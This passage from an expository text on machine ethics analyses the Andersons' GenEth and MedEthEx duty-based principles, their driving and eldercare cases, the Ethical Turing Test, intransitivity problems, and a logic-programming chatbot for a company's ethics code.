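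In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the medication. The ethicist judges that the system should notify, and gives as the reason that harm is present if it does not. GenEth then applies a rule to turn this reason into a duty. The duty is to maximise a feature that is present in the preferable action or absent from the other, and to minimise one that is absent from the preferable action or present in the other. GenEth therefore proposes a duty to minimise harm, and the ethicist confirms it. The program then sets up the smallest scale that can express the difference, from −1 to +1, and gives notifying +1 and not notifying −1.

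In the second case, the medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist judges that the system should not notify. The preferable action lacks the relevant feature, benefit, so the rule yields a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and GenEth changes it to a duty to maximise benefit. The preferable action then does worse on the only duty in the case, but by assumption a preferable action must do better on at least one duty. Widening the scale for benefit would not help, so the program prompts the ethicist for another feature. The ethicist answers that not notifying respects the patient's autonomy. GenEth adds a duty to maximise respect for autonomy and returns the ethicist to the first case, where notifying also goes against the patient's wishes.

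The third case forces a wider scale. The medication would now make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the ethicist judges that the system should notify. On the scales so far, this case has exactly the same values as the one about comfort, with the opposite verdict. GenEth treats that as a contradiction, since an action cannot be right in one case and wrong in another that is ethically identical. It asks the ethicist to reverse one of the verdicts, name a new feature or allow more degrees of an existing one. The ethicist extends the scale for benefit to run from −2 to +2 and gives the new case the extreme values. The learned principle now has three clauses:

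$$
\begin{aligned}
& \Delta\text{harm} \ge 1\\
\text{or}\quad & \Delta\text{benefit} \ge 3\\
\text{or}\quad & \Delta\text{harm} \ge -1,\ \ \Delta\text{benefit} \ge -3,\ \ \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1
\end{aligned}
$$

(The harm differential measures how well the duty to minimise harm is met, so a positive number means less harm.) These bounds are the same as those in MedEthEx's harm, benefit and low-stakes clauses. MedEthEx's fourth clause, for fully autonomous refusals, is missing because respect for autonomy has only one degree here.

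Anderson and Anderson count this as a first validation, because GenEth recovered duties and scales that MedEthEx had assumed. The result shows that the dialogue can recover them, but it is weak evidence that another ethicist would arrive at the same list, because the researchers knew which duties they were looking for when they chose the cases and answered the program's questions.

The final case, which goes beyond MedEthEx, again involves a medication with only a small benefit, but the patient does not respond at all. The ethicist judges that the system should notify, because someone ought to know that the patient is not responding. The case has the same values as the comfort case but a different verdict, so GenEth reports another contradiction. This time the ethicist adds a feature, interaction. The principle gains a clause, Δinteraction ≥ 1, and its last clause gains the bound Δinteraction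 ≥ −1.

GenEth lets the ethicist reverse a verdict that clashes with another verdict, which brings it closer to reflective equilibrium than the Andersons' earlier procedure, in which only the principle changed. It is still a limited form of reflective equilibrium, because when a verdict clashes with the principle, GenEth always changes the principle.

Requiring ethicists to explain each contradiction is useful because they have to say how they think the two cases differ. But the program cannot check whether the explanation is a good one. An ethicist who thinks less of rude patients could resolve a contradiction by entering rudeness as a feature, and GenEth would learn a duty from it. Since an ethicist can always add another feature or degree, no pair of verdicts could show that the list of duties is wrong.

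### Six driving cases

The 2014 article applies GenEth to an automatic system that has to decide whether to take control of a car when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit an object. The numbers in each bracket correspond to five duties, in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. The article only numbers the cases, so the names here are for convenience.

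| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear lane: the driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Weaving: the driver goes in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. Hospital: the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
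| 4. Hay bale: the driver, alone, brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. Speeding: the driver is far above the limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Pedestrian: the driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

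In the hay-bale case, the driver cannot change lanes, and if the car brakes suddenly, the vehicle behind will hit it. Taking control presumably means driving into the hay, which does some damage but avoids a worse crash. The pedestrian case has no value for the duty to avoid collisions, because that duty covers damage to vehicles, and injuring a person comes under harm.

GenEth finds its bounds the same way MedEthEx does, but starts over whenever the ethicist enters a new case. After the clear-lane case, only the first three duties exist. Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 is enough to exclude the reversed case, so the whole principle is Δautonomy ≥ −1.

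The principle so far is too simple to handle the weaving case. The reverse of that case, with a lane differential of −2 and an autonomy differential of 2, wrongly satisfies the principle, so GenEth adds a lower bound of −1 on the lane differential. The weaving case itself fails the autonomy bound, so it needs a separate clause, Δlane ≥ 1.

The hospital case introduces the duties about speed and harm but leaves the principle as it was, because the existing clauses already give the right answer. The hay-bale case then widens the scales for collisions and harm. Its reverse has an autonomy differential of 2 and would pass the autonomy clause, so that clause gets a harm bound of −3. The hay-bale case also needs a new clause, Δcollision ≥ 1. The principle has developed as follows:

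$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{After case 1:}\quad & \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1\\[4pt]
\text{After case 2:}\quad & \Delta\text{lane} \ge -1,\ \ \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1\\
\text{or}\quad & \Delta\text{lane} \ge 1\\[4pt]
\text{After case 4:}\quad & \Delta\text{lane} \ge 1\\
\text{or}\quad & \Delta\text{lane} \ge -1,\ \ \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1,\ \ \Delta\text{harm} \ge -3\\
\text{or}\quad & \Delta\text{collision} \ge 1
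\end{aligned}
$$

The collision clause is a doubtful inference from the hay bale case. Taking control is better there by one point for collisions and by four points for harm, and the natural reason to take control is to keep the driver from being hurt. A clause about harm would have excluded the negative cases just as well. None of the four cases distinguishes between the two explanations, and GenEth produced the less likely one.

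With all six cases, GenEth arrives at five clauses:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{lane:}\quad & \Delta\text{lane} \ge 1\\
\text{collision:}\quad & \Delta\text{collision} \ge 1\\
\text{harm:}\quad & \Delta\text{harm} \ge 1\\
\text{speed:}\quad & \Delta\text{speed} \ge 1,\ \ \Delta\text{harm} \ge -1\\
\text{autonomy:}\quad & \Delta\text{lane} \ge -1,\ \ \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1,\\
& \Delta\text{speed} \ge -1,\ \ \Delta\text{harm} \ge -1
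\end{aligned}
$$

The speed clause needs its harm bound because the system would otherwise take control from the driver in the hospital case, who is trying to save a passenger. Anderson and Anderson summarize the principle in plain words: staying in lane is important, the system should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

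The article also lists which clause covers which case, but two entries are the wrong way round. It assigns the clear-lane case to the speed clause and the speeding case to the autonomy clause. Neither fits. The clear-lane case has a speed differential of 0, and the speeding case has an autonomy differential of −2. Working through the numbers again gives this:

| Clause | Cases it covers |
|---|---|
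| Lane | Weaving |
| Collision | Hay bale |
| Harm | Hospital, hay bale, pedestrian |
| Speed | Speeding |
| Autonomy | Clear lane |

The program may simply have displayed the clauses in a different order from the article. The matching still matters, because the Andersons want a machine to justify an action by naming the clause behind it and the judged cases behind that clause, and a justification that cites the wrong case is useless. The corrected table also shows that the harm clause already covers the hay-bale case, so the principle would still be complete and consistent without the collision clause.

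### Does the principle put actions in order?

Anderson and Anderson say that a principle of this kind defines a transitive relation, so if one action ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first also ranks above the third. A machine could therefore sort all its possible actions into groups, from most to least preferable, with actions in the same group equally good. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) design ethical robots that sort their actions this way and may carry out any action in the top group.

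The driving principle does not produce such an ordering. This check and the ones below are not in the Andersons' articles, but anyone can repeat them with the five clauses. Suppose a person is standing in the road and the car can do three things, with all other duty values equal.

| Option | Staying in lane | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on and hit the person | 1 | −1 |
| Brake within the lane, with a small risk to the person | 1 | 1 |
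| Leave the lane and spare the person | −1 | 2 |

Driving on scores two points higher than leaving the lane on the duty to stay in lane, so under the lane clause it is ethically preferable to hit the person. Leaving the lane scores three points higher on the duty to prevent harm, so under the harm clause it is preferable to spare them. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other.

One could read *p* as "at least as good as", so that two actions which supersede each other count as equally good. The Andersons' wording gives this some support, since they describe the initial principle, which is true of every pair, as stating that all actions are equally preferable. The earlier article, however, treats ties as negative cases that a principle should not cover. On this reading, the car may either hit the person or change lanes, but the relation still doesn't order the actions. Driving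 on is at least as good as leaving the lane, by the lane clause. Leaving the lane is at least as good as braking, by the harm clause, because it prevents one more point of harm. Transitivity then requires driving on to be at least as good as braking, but no clause supports this. Braking is better than driving on, because it has the same value for the lane and prevents two more points of harm.

MedEthEx's principle could also rank two actions each above the other, but never in the dilemma for which it was built. GenEth's driving principle does so within its own dilemma, which started with questions that included whether to take over from a driver about to hit an object. When a driver is about to hit an empty parked car and nobody is in danger, the collision clause favors taking control because that prevents the collision. The autonomy clause favors leaving the driver alone because it sets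 no bound on collisions.

This happens often. The differentials for collisions, speed and harm can each take nine values, and those for lane and autonomy can each take five, which makes 9 × 9 × 9 × 5 × 5 = 18,225 combinations. Of these, 12,995 (71%) satisfy the principle in both orders, compared with 21% for MedEthEx. The percentage isn't an error rate, because real traffic would not produce all the combinations equally often. But it does reflect the structure of the principle, in which three clauses each test a single duty and ignore the others. Whenever one action is better for the lane and the other is better for preventing harm, the principle therefore prefers each action to the other.

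Anderson and Anderson concede that the principle comes from relatively few cases and does not cover everything one would expect of a driving system, and they expect more cases to refine it. If an ethicist judged that, with a person in the road, leaving the lane is better than driving on, GenEth would have to put a harm bound of −2 on the lane clause, and driving on would no longer win. But adding this case would only reduce the number of double preferences from 12,995 to 11,195. The collision clause would still have no bound on harm, so the principle would still rank saving a car's bumper above saving a cyclist, and also saving the cyclist above saving the bumper.

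More cases would work better if someone chose them with this problem in mind. GenEth already prompts its user for certain kinds of cases, such as those that contradict earlier ones or involve combinations of duties that the principle does not yet contain. Neither article describes a search for pairs that the principle ranks both ways, although a computer could check 18,225 combinations almost instantly and show the ethicist the most troubling ones.

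Michael Anderson gave a different kind of answer in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Asked whether a machine might go back and forth forever between two opposing duties, he replied that if the duties are so closely tied, the machine can pick either action when its time is up. That seems right for real ties, but the driving principle also treats a lane marking and a person's life as tied.

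The overlaps also weaken one of the arguments for ILP. Anderson and Anderson compared it with other ways of learning from cases. Support vector machines, a statistical method, can handle complicated relations between duties but provide almost no explanation for their answers. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, are easier to follow, but the Andersons found that a tree learned from the same driving cases covers fewer new cases than GenEth's clauses and is harder to read. They count the wider coverage as an advantage, but it is one only if the additional answers are good, and a clause that covers a new case in both orders doesn't determine which action is preferable.

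### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by comparing them with the judgments of ethicists. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its answers to questions. An ethicist and the machine each choose the preferable action in the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's. The Andersons do not specify what number is significant.

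Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment (MedEthEx's dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were training cases. The driving questions, for example, covered all six cases in the table above and two new ones. In one new case the driver is slightly above the speed limit, and in the other the driver brakes for a bale of hay with nobody close behind.

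Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. All five ethicists agreed with it in 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and a majority did in the other 11. Anderson and Anderson call the result promising and conclude that there is a consensus among these ethicists in all 28.

One of the five, however, was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four disagreed with it in three, three, four and seven dilemmas. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, which is still high. The majorities suffer more. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 dilemmas, and no dilemma had more than two of them, so six dilemmas must have had two dissenters and five must have had one. All the dissenters were among the four outside ethicists. In six of the 28 dilemmas, then, the outsiders were split two against two, and the project's ethicist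 supplied the majority. (These figures follow from the published totals. The article does not give them.)

The training questions also measure something different from the new ones. A learned principle is complete and consistent, so on a training case the system can only repeat the verdict it learned. When an outside ethicist agrees, this shows that the ethicist shares the judgment used in training, which matters because the method presupposes a consensus. Only the other questions, about 11, test whether the principle extends correctly to new cases, but the published percentages combine both kinds.

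In this small test, the ethicists disagreed most about the refused treatment, the medical dilemma on which Anderson and Anderson had built their first system. The Andersons say that this matters less because nobody is likely to let a machine decide such an ethically sensitive question by itself. But they had started with medical ethics because they expected the most agreement there, so the result is still awkward for their method.

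Every question also had only two actions, so the test could not show whether the principle can rank three or more. A principle can match ethicists on every pair they judge and still fail to rank a robot's options consistently.

### What agreement with ethicists can show

The Andersons' test is related to the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. In that test, people try to tell a machine's moral judgments from a human's. Critics have mostly discussed whether passing it would make a machine a moral agent. Stahl (2004) argues that computers in their current form are not candidates for moral agency, mainly because they do not understand the data they process. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends the opposite position, that an artificial intelligence counts as acting morally if it behaves well enough in such a test.

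The Andersons claim much less. They want machines to choose acceptable actions, whether or not the machines are moral agents. Stahl's point about meaning still affects how to interpret the 88% agreement. The ethicists answered questions in words, while GenEth works on duty values that people supply. In a real dilemma, it is often hard to notice that the passenger is ill or that the vehicle behind is too close, and the test does not measure this ability. The Andersons suggested raising agreement by rewording the questions to emphasize the ethical features. Agreement might well rise, but the ethicists, like GenEth, would then rely more on other people to identify those features.

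Researchers who test language models have run into the same difficulty. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares six models with people on moral problems, and one of its research questions is whether the results change when the description of a problem already picks out the morally relevant features. It therefore uses both traditional dilemmas and new scenarios designed to test moral sensitivity.

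Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, consider any such test insufficient for evaluating a system's behaviour. They propose verification as a better standard, in which designers make a system transparent and have it represent explicitly how its decisions follow from norms. GenEth does quite well by this standard because anyone can read its clauses. The driving principle also shows why verification is worth the effort. Reading five clauses reveals that the principle ranks hitting a person above leaving a lane, which 140 answers from ethicists had not revealed.

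It also matters who the judges are. Aharoni (2024) ran a modified Moral Turing Test in which 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or the language model GPT-4 had written them, and they rated GPT-4's as better. Such ratings measure how good moral reasoning seems to the public, and persuasive writing can raise them without improving the verdict. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson said she relied on specialists because applied ethicists who know a domain have an expertise that others lack. Agreement with them is stronger evidence to the extent that she is right. That is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have looked for the same biases in philosophers' judgments as in everyone else's.

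Agreement with experts also depends a great deal on the form of answer one asks for. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 dilemmas, each with a list by philosophers of the points a good moral analysis should contain. When three leading models wrote free analyses of 100 of these dilemmas, they scored between 68 and 72 out of 100 on the philosophers' lists. When the same models wrote their own lists instead, they captured between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original test underestimated the models. That may be right, but it is also easier to cover many points in a list than in an argued answer. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% with its lists and scored 54 with its free analyses, so a high list score is weak evidence that a model reasons well.

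Zhu and Lazar also report that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Some of the apparent disagreement with experts therefore came from how the experts had written the answer key. The Ethical Turing Test can't reveal this kind of problem because it counts every mismatch against the system, even when the ethicist has misread the question or made a mistake.

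One can also test moral choices without an answer key by checking whether they are consistent with one another. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, treat transitivity as a minimum requirement for a decision-maker that is supposed to weigh moral values, because without it no ranking of the values could explain the choices. They gave five language models pairs of moral violations, such as a betrayal of loyalty and an act of cruelty, and recorded how likely each model was to call one worse. Each model received 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. The model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only 8 when the researchers required each choice to have a probability of at least 90%. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the result in 26 of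 30 comparisons. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning steps that might have changed their answers, so the results don't show the best they can do.

The language models' inconsistency varies with the wording, whereas GenEth's comes from its clauses and is the same every time, which makes it much easier to find and repair. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a tidy ranking of moral values. For three of them (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok), this ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. The majority view of the five ethicists is also an aggregate, so it too can have a structure that no individual's answers have. It agreed with GenEth's principles in all 28 dilemmas, but the only individual ethicist who did so was the one who had worked on the principles.

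## Machines that act on learned rules: eldercare robots and customer-service monitors

A robot in a care home has to choose repeatedly while the facts change, unlike an ethicist answering a test question, who gets a fixed set of facts all at once. A patient who refuses her tablet at noon may be comfortable at one o'clock and in considerable pain by four. To act on a learned principle, the robot has to keep its duty values up to date and consult the principle whenever they change.

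The Andersons first tried this with EthEl (short for "ethical eldercare"), which reminds patients to take their medication. They later worked with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on a robot that chooses among six quite different activities. In Italy, Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi have used ILP to fill in details that a company's code of ethics leaves open.

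### What the reminder knows about the drug

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe a robot that reminds a patient to take her medication while balancing three duties: ensuring that she benefits from it, preventing the harm that might follow from not taking it, and respecting her autonomy. They assume she is a competent adult. The robot violates her autonomy if it reminds her too often or reports her refusal too soon.

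The robot has no medical knowledge of its own. An overseer, who would typically be a physician, enters five things:

- the time at which the patient should take the medication
- the most harm that could result if she does not take it (none, some or considerable)
- the number of hours until that harm would be complete
- the most good that she can expect from taking it
- the number of hours until that good would be lost

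The robot uses these entries to calculate how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and it adjusts the values as time passes. The Andersons run the learning program while they design the software and then build the finished principle into the robot, which doesn't learn anything on the ward.

The principle is MedEthEx's rule for challenging a refusal, except that it omits the question of whether the refusal is fully autonomous. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a numerical version for deciding whether to notify the overseer. It has the same three clauses as GenEth's dialogue about medication. The harm clause requires a differential of at least 1, the benefit clause requires at least 3, and the low-stakes clause requires at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy. Notifying is preferable if its differentials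 satisfy at least one clause, and the same test applies to not notifying with the signs reversed.

### An afternoon in numbers

Suppose a patient should take a painkiller at noon. Her doctor enters that the drug does considerable good (2), which is lost after four hours without it, and that missing it causes some harm (1), which reaches its maximum after eight hours. Anderson and Anderson describe the duty values as a function of the maximum effect and the number of hours. The simplest such function is a steady rise, which the invented timeline below assumes. Notifying after *t* hours has the values (*t*/8, *t*/2, −1) for harm, benefit and autonomy, and not notifying has the same values with opposite signs.

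| Time | Notify | Do not notify | Differentials for notifying | Preferable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −2) | Do not notify |
| 1 p.m. | (0.125, 0.5, −1) | (−0.125, −0.5, 1) | (0.25, 1, −2) | Do not notify |
| 2 p.m. | (0.25, 1, −1) | (−0.25, −1, 1) | (0.5, 2, −2) | Do not notify |
| 3 p.m. | (0.375, 1.5, −1) | (−0.375, −1.5, 1) | (0.75, 3, −2) | Both |
| 4 p.m. | (0.5, 2, −1) | (−0.5, −2, 1) | (1, 4, −2) | Notify |

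At noon the robot reminds her to take her tablet, and she says she will take it later. For the next three hours, no clause supports notifying and the low-stakes clause supports not notifying, so the robot leaves her alone. At exactly three o'clock, each action is preferable to the other, because the benefit clause supports notifying while the low-stakes clause still supports not notifying. A minute later, only the benefit clause applies. At four, the harm clause also begins to support notifying.

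When the balance of duties shifts, the robot can remind the patient before e-mailing the doctor. It compares reminding with not reminding in a similar way, and issues a reminder once reminding is preferable. In an example Anderson and Anderson imagine, the robot returns to the patient with a second reminder and looks for a nurse only if he ignores that one too. In our case, the robot would give the patient her second reminder shortly after three and e-mail her doctor if she refused again.

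The same arithmetic gives a general rule for any drug, provided the values rise steadily and considerable harm counts as 2, as on MedEthEx's scale:

| What the doctor enters | When notifying becomes preferable |
|---|---|
| Considerable harm | After a quarter of the hours entered |
| Some harm | After half of the hours entered |
| Considerable good | After three quarters of the hours entered |
| Some good | Never |

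This agrees with the Andersons' description in Scientific American, in which the robot notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. It also makes the robot's behaviour depend heavily on the doctor's estimates. Entering considerable harm instead of some harm, or 12 hours instead of 24, halves the time until the robot contacts the overseer. Two doctors who disagree about a drug would therefore get different behaviour from the same principle.

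The cases that ethicists judged do not determine the timing either. In GenEth's dialogue, the ethicist decided against notifying when the benefit differential was 2 (the drug would make the patient a little more comfortable) and in favour when it was 4 (debilitating symptoms would vanish). Nobody judged a case in between. The program set the bound at 3 because that is the smallest whole number that separates the two cases, but any number above 2 and up to 4 would also separate them. On the timeline above, the benefit clause could therefore take effect at any time after two o'clock and no later than four. The range for harm is wider. The judged case had a differential of 2, and a bound just above 0 would have fitted, so the harm clause could start to apply at any time from a few minutes after noon to eight in the evening.

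This freedom hardly matters when duty values are whole numbers, since no case falls between the judged ones. But a robot whose values rise continuously is affected, because most of its job is choosing when to act. An ethicist could easily fix this by judging a few intermediate cases, such as one where the patient has already lost half of a considerable benefit, and GenEth would then narrow the bounds.

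### The Nao robot and the imagined EthEl

The Andersons put the reminder's principle into Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao can find and walk up to a patient, bring her the medication, talk with her in natural language and e-mail the overseer. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. They call it a prototype and acknowledge that it can choose among only a few options.

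The Ethical Turing Test evaluated the principle, not the robot. Medication reminders were one of its four domains, so there is some evidence that other ethicists accept the principle's verdicts. But the test described fixed situations in words, so it doesn't show whether the robot notices that a patient has only pretended to swallow a tablet, or whether patients find the second reminder helpful or irritating.

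The name EthEl also refers to a more capable robot that the Andersons have so far described only in a story. This EthEl starts the day on its charger in an assisted-living facility. Once its batteries are full, the duty to do good overrides the duty to maintain itself, and it makes its rounds, fetching drinks and carrying messages. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, EthEl interrupts its rounds because ignoring him would violate the duty to prevent harm. Later its batteries run low, and the duty to maintain itself becomes more pressing until EthEl returns to its charger.

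In the story the robot always looks for the best available action. Many safety measures for robots only forbid certain actions, and a robot that merely obeyed prohibitions could stand in its corner all day while a resident called for help. Anderson and Anderson want ethical considerations to lead a robot to help people as well as avoid harming them. They count staying awake instead of going into standby as an ethical choice, because it uses energy and shortens the robot's life. Their design is more ambitious than a list of prohibitions, but a mistake in the principle is also more serious because the principle governs everything the robot does.

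### Six actions and seven duties

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), a set of slides, describes a later system called a value-driven agent. It has six actions: charging its battery, reminding a patient about medication, engaging with a patient, warning a patient, notifying an overseer and seeking a task.

The agent's sensors feed a list of ten perceptions:

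- two about the battery: low, or fully charged
- three about medication: it is time for a reminder, the robot has given one, or the patient has refused
- five about the patient's activity and the robot's response: persistent immobility, no interaction, the robot has engaged with the patient, it has warned the patient, or the patient has ignored the warning

The software uses these perceptions to fill in a table, which Anderson and colleagues call the action matrix. It has a row for each action and a column for each of seven duties. The agent applies its principle to the rows, finds the ethically preferable action and passes it to the software that moves the robot. When the perceptions change, it fills in the table again.

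In the slides, Anderson and colleagues give one complete matrix. Its values for three of the duties (minimising harm, minimising non-interaction and preventing immobility) are 0 for every action. The table below shows the other four duties, with the actions across the top:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
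| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Do good to the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The agent chooses to remind the patient. Three of the actions are easy to rule out without any principle, because another action is at least as good on every duty and better on at least one. Reminding is better than engaging in this way, and charging is better than both warning and notifying. That leaves charging, reminding and seeking a task, each of which satisfies one duty that the other two violate.

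Each of the three actions has values that add up to −1, so the choice between them depends on the principle. Reminding scores two points higher than charging on honouring commitments and two points lower on readiness. It also scores two points higher than seeking a task on commitments, but two points lower on doing good. A principle that selects reminding therefore has to give a commitment priority over an equal difference in either readiness or good done to the patient. That is a substantive moral view, and Ross, who thought promises very stringent, would have been sympathetic to it.

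The slides also show a change in how the Andersons think about reminders. EthEl reminded the patient because of the good the drug would do and the harm that missing it would cause. In the matrix, reminding scores −1 for doing good and gets credit for honouring a commitment. The robot reminds the patient at the appointed time because it has committed to do so, whether or not she stands to lose much yet. This suits a first reminder better than the old scheme, under which the patient has nothing to lose at noon.

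Warning scores −1 for respect for autonomy, and notifying scores −2. Someone had to choose that difference and decide which perceptions change the harm score from 0 to a violation. These choices are moral judgments, just as the ethicists' verdicts are. If a designer scored notifying at only −1, the robot would be quicker to report people, even with the same principle.

On the other hand, the design makes checking fairly easy. If each of the ten perceptions is either true or false, and they alone determine the matrix, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matrices, each with 15 pairs of actions. A computer can quickly make all 15,360 comparisons and list every pair in which each action supersedes the other. Designers of a care robot have good reason to do this before they switch it on, because GenEth's driving principle contained many such pairs, which nobody would have guessed from the six training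 cases.

Such pairs would also disrupt the sorting the robot uses to find its top group of actions, and so would a circle of preferences. If reminding were preferable to charging, charging to seeking a task, and seeking a task to reminding, no action would belong at the top, and the result could depend on which pair the software compared first. In Anderson and Anderson's design, the robot treats its chosen action as a goal and reaches it through smaller steps, such as walking and speaking, to which it does not apply the principle.

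Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, report building the agent both as a simulation and on a real eldercare robot. This demonstrates that sensing, scoring and sorting can run together on a physical machine. A study in which the robot spent several weeks with residents, and nurses recorded when they would have acted differently, would test much more than this demonstration does.

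### Explaining a choice by clause and case

The Andersons want a robot to justify its choice by citing the clause that led to it and, as an analogy, a judged case from which the program learned that clause.

Suppose the patient who refused her painkiller refuses again at ten past three, the robot e-mails her doctor, and she wants to know why. The robot acted on the clause that requires a benefit differential of at least 3. That clause comes from a case in which a drug would make debilitating symptoms vanish and the ethicist judged that the system should notify the overseer. So the robot could reply that she was about to lose a considerable benefit, and that an ethicist had approved of notifying the overseer in a comparable case.

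She could check this explanation and dispute it, which she could not easily do with the output of a neural network. She might point out that the benefit differential at ten past three is about 3.2, while in the ethicist's case it was 4, because the patient in that case stood to lose the whole benefit and she had lost only about four fifths of it. A careful explanation would mention the difference. She might also object that the drug never helps her much. The robot could not answer that objection from the clause or the case, because the figure for the expected benefit came from her doctor. It can explain how it got from the duty values to the action, but it can only say which person or sensor supplied the values.

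The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists work from 2018 onwards on explanation in the value-driven agent. It lists Beishui Liao of Zhejiang University's Institute of Logic and Cognition among the people involved. Liao and the Andersons describe the agent's explanations using formal argumentation. This branch of logic represents a problem as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. An argument is acceptable if nothing attacks it, or if acceptable arguments defeat every argument that does.

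The matrix above can serve as a simplified illustration, constructed for this purpose, with an argument for each action. The argument for seeking a task is that it does the patient good. The argument for reminding attacks that argument because the principle ranks keeping the commitment above that good, and it attacks the argument for charging in the same way. No other action is preferable to reminding, so nothing attacks the argument for reminding and the agent can accept it. A resident who asks why the robot did not come and chat can be given the argument for engaging and the reason it was defeated. The network of arguments covers all six actions at once, whereas an explanation by clause and case covers one pair at a time.

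Argumentation also suits cases where two actions supersede each other. Their arguments attack each other, and the theory offers a cautious and a permissive standard for resolving this. Under the cautious standard, neither argument is acceptable, so the robot has no justified action and would have to ask a person. Under the permissive standard, it may accept either one, which is in effect what Michael Anderson suggests when he says a machine can pick either action when its time is up. This seems fine for a choice between two errands, but when one of the actions might leave a patient in pain, the cautious standard is safer, provided someone is there to answer.

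### Filling the gaps in a company's code

A company's code of ethics lists duties such as honesty, confidentiality and empathy without assigning numbers to them, and employees have to work out what these duties mean on the telephone. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) want a customer-service chatbot to follow such a code. They argue that experts cannot write in advance all the intermediate rules that connect a word like "honesty" to a particular sales pitch, so the program should learn these rules from examples.

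Dyoub and colleagues wrongly describe MedEthEx and EthEl as computing a weighted sum of duties. The Andersons rejected fixed weights and published clauses with lower bounds. The chatbot that Dyoub and colleagues built does not weigh duties. It classifies an answer as unethical if the answer meets a rule's conditions, and it has no degrees of dishonesty to compare with degrees of helpfulness.

Dyoub and colleagues write the rules in answer set programming (ASP), a logic language well suited to rules with exceptions. A rule in ASP can require some things to be true and let the program assume that others are false unless something establishes them. For example, a rule might be "give the customer the information he asks for, unless it is confidential". The chatbot provides the information if nothing marks it as confidential, but if someone later adds that it is confidential, the conclusion no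 longer follows. Dyoub and colleagues chose ASP because they regard ethical rules as default rules of this kind. Ross's prima facie duties also hold by default, but they give way to whichever duty is stronger in the circumstances, whereas a default rule gives way only to exceptions that somebody has written down or that the program has learned.

The chatbot begins with very little ethical knowledge, for instance that it is unethical to give a customer incorrect information. A trainer then types in customers' requests and possible answers, and says whether each answer is unethical. The system converts the sentences into logical facts. An ILP program called ILED looks for rules that fit the trainer's verdicts, using only the three conditions that the designers allow: no evidence supports the answer, it spreads a false belief, and it exploits emotions.

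The published demonstration concerns honesty in advertising. These are its first five examples, with the rules put into words:

| | Facts about the answer | Trainer's verdict | Learned rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight; no evidence supports this | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
| 2 | Evidence supports it | Not unethical | An answer is unethical if no evidence supports it |
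| 3 | Tells customers that they will become fat without the product; exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
| 4 | Exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Not unethical | An answer is unethical if no evidence supports it, or if it spreads a false belief |
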